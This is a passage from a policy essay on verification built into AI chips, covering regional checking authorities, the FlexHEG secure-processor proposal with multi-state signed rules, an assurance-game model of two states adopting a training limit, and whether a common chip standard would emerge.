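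Some US allies already worry about depending on American suppliers. CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter partly because of American control over its software. Buyers of AI chips already depend on firmware that only the chips' designer can sign, so a location check adds little to that dependence, but a remote off-switch would add a great deal. Gomes cites researcher Lennart Heim's warning that such a switch could significantly deter use even among allies.

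Gomes proposes that regional authorities carry out the checks, under bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Four of the five countries named in the November rule belong to ASEAN. Together they could run the landmark servers, keep the chip registry and tell BIS only about chips that failed the checks. They would also have more bargaining power than Malaysia has alone. Each member might be tempted to go easy on its own companies, so BIS would need some way to test the authority, perhaps by occasionally moving a few chips without telling it.

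### Rules that several states must sign

A regional authority would still be checking compliance with American rules. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a proposal for chips that enforce rules several states have agreed on. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) describes a secure processor that sits with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. Its approach rests on four parts:

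- The secure processor decides whether a computation complies with the current rules.
- Connections to the AI chip supply the information for that decision, and can prevent a program from loading until the secure processor has approved it.
- Sensors detect attempts to open the enclosure and permanently disable the chip. The memo suggests nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, as one way to do this.
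- A battery or a fail-safe circuit keeps the protection working if someone cuts the power.

Suppose two states agree to ban training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer submits its training program, and the secure processors calculate how many operations it needs, including those on other chips in the cluster. If the total is below the limit, the program loads. No outsider has to see the model or the data. The memo argues that chips that enforce the rules locally would remove the need for a central registry, location checks and even human inspections.

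States could later change the limit without replacing the hardware. Each chip would hold the public keys of the participating states and accept a new rule only with enough of their signatures. If all five members of a group had to sign, the others could not impose a rule on any state, but any one member could block the repair of a serious bug. If four signatures were enough, four members could overrule the fifth. Two rivals would presumably each insist that their own signature be required.

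Gomes wants rules to expire unless the states renew them, so the states would also have to decide what happens when they disagree about renewal. If the limits simply lapse, either state can end the agreement by refusing to renew. If the chips stop working instead, either state can shut down the other's data centres, though it would lose its own governed chips as well. A state with a large hidden stock of ordinary chips would suffer less from a shutdown and could threaten one to get its way. Letting the limits lapse after a long notice period looks safer.

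Open designs would help, but as with Caliptra, they could not prove that a finished chip matched the published design. Each state would probably want to take apart chips picked at random from the other's production. The self-destruct mechanism would worry both states, because an attacker who learned to trigger it remotely could destroy a country's AI chips in minutes.

FlexHEG is also a long way from use. The memo's goal was to demonstrate convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but Ansari's 2026 survey found no working prototype of the secure metering that a training limit needs. The memo's scope also excludes securing the assembly chain, including detecting and inspecting chip factories. Even with a guarantee on every FlexHEG chip, a rival would learn nothing about ordinary chips made in an undeclared factory.

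### Two states and a training limit

States A and B each decide whether to put their AI chips under a verified limit. The numbers in this table are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B adopts | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A stays out** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Two rival states deciding whether to adopt face what game theorists call an assurance game. Both states prefer joint adoption to any other outcome. The worst outcome for either state is to adopt alone, because the other can then race ahead. If neither has adopted, neither gains by adopting alone.

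Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B adopting. Adopting gives A an average of 4*p*, and staying out gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A does better by adopting only if *p* is more than 2/3. If each state is only 60 per cent confident that the other will adopt, both stay out and get 2, although both wanted to adopt together and get 4.

More goodwill would help somewhat. If good relations made joint adoption worth 5 to each state instead of 4, the required confidence would fall from 67 to 50 per cent. But A can't observe B's goodwill, and B has an incentive to claim it whatever it intends.

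Verification can raise *p* directly by giving A evidence about what B has done. It also limits the damage if A is wrong, because A can discover that B has stayed out and withdraw early. If early withdrawal raises the payoff from adopting alone from 0 to 1.5, the required confidence falls to 33 per cent. A could then adopt at its original confidence of 60 per cent, even if relations had not improved.

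The table may also overstate how much the states value a joint limit. Suppose a state that stays out while the other adopts gets 5, because a lead in AI is worth more to it than a joint limit. Staying out is then better whatever the rival does, and neither confidence nor friendly statements can change that, but a check on compliance can. If A discovers cheating with probability *d* and then withdraws, so that both return to 2, a cheating B gets 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* on average. This is less than the 4 from honest adoption if *d* is more than 1/3. The check does not have to be perfect, but A has to detect cheating in time and be willing to withdraw.

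FlexHEG could reduce the risk of going first. Both states could install the hardware before any limit was in force, and sign the limit only after each had inspected the other's chips. If one of them withdrew before then, the other would have spent money on the hardware but would not have fallen behind in AI development.

Hidden chips remain the hardest problem. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a common training format. At 40 per cent of that rate, it completes about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 100 days, so 29,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time. The median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 is almost five times that number. A state could put the guarantee on 99 per cent of 10 million chips and still have 100,000 left for a secret project. The registries, customs records and inspections that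 FlexHEG was supposed to make unnecessary would therefore still matter, at least until most ordinary chips had worn out.

### One standard or many

Gomes argues that leading AI states will accept verification in their chips out of self-interest, because the alternative is fragmented regulation. Chipmakers would rather comply with one multilateral standard than with many national ones, and governments would get a more precise tool than an embargo. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

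The weakest premise is that national rules will multiply without a common standard. Gomes cites the AI bills introduced in 42 American states in 2025 and countries' inconsistent definitions of "AI". Those bills concern AI in general, not functions in chips, and fewer than 10 per cent of the bills tracked became law. The main legal requirement under way for chips is the American one in the defence bill, and many states have no rule. The more immediate danger is a direct conflict, in which Washington requires a location check and Beijing refuses chips that have one. A common standard would not resolve that unless one of the two governments changed its mind about tracking.

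Chipmakers would probably prefer one standard to many if those were the only choices, especially for functions that need new circuits. CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million, so several national versions could be very expensive. But a location check in firmware costs under $1 million, and even ten national versions would be a small expense for Nvidia. Nvidia has also shown with the H20 that it will make a separate chip for one country if the market is large enough.

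Chipmakers can also hope for no standard at all, as the Semiconductor Industry Association's opposition to the Chip Security Act suggests. Suppose having no standard costs a chipmaker nothing, one standard costs it 3 units and many standards cost it 10. It should then support a single standard only if it thinks the chance of ending up with many is above 30 per cent. Few chip rules are in sight, so it may be reasonable to wait.

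The premise that governments will trade market access for verification has better support. Gomes cites the US Validated End User programme, which since 2007 has let approved foreign buyers, at first in China, import sensitive goods without individual licences. The abandoned 2025 framework extended the idea to AI data centres. Both precedents show that the US government will relax controls in return for verification. But it set the conditions in each case and could change them alone, so neither shows that it will share the power to decide what to verify.

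Chipmakers also need the buyer's government to allow imports. The United States has licensed H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government still hasn't approved large-scale imports. Chipmakers therefore can't count on access to China's market as a reward for building verification into their chips.

Gomes compares the pressure for a common standard to the pressure that led nearly 200 countries to adopt the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards. Airlines need common rules because their aircraft cross borders every day, and an aircraft that other countries won't let land loses much of its value. An AI chip, by contrast, can spend its whole working life in one building under one country's rules. Countries lose much less by disagreeing about chips, so the pressure to harmonise should be weaker.

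The argument is stronger for a common technical format than for a common authority. Gomes also wants open standards for the messages that chips and verifiers exchange, while each maker keeps its own design. Nvidia, Google and Huawei could all produce signed replies in the same format, and each government could choose which keys and verifiers to trust. TPM 2.0 already works roughly this way, with common commands and Chinese algorithms for the Chinese market. If Washington and Beijing later wanted to agree on a limit, both could already read the chips' replies, and they would have to negotiate only the limit, the inspections and who signs.
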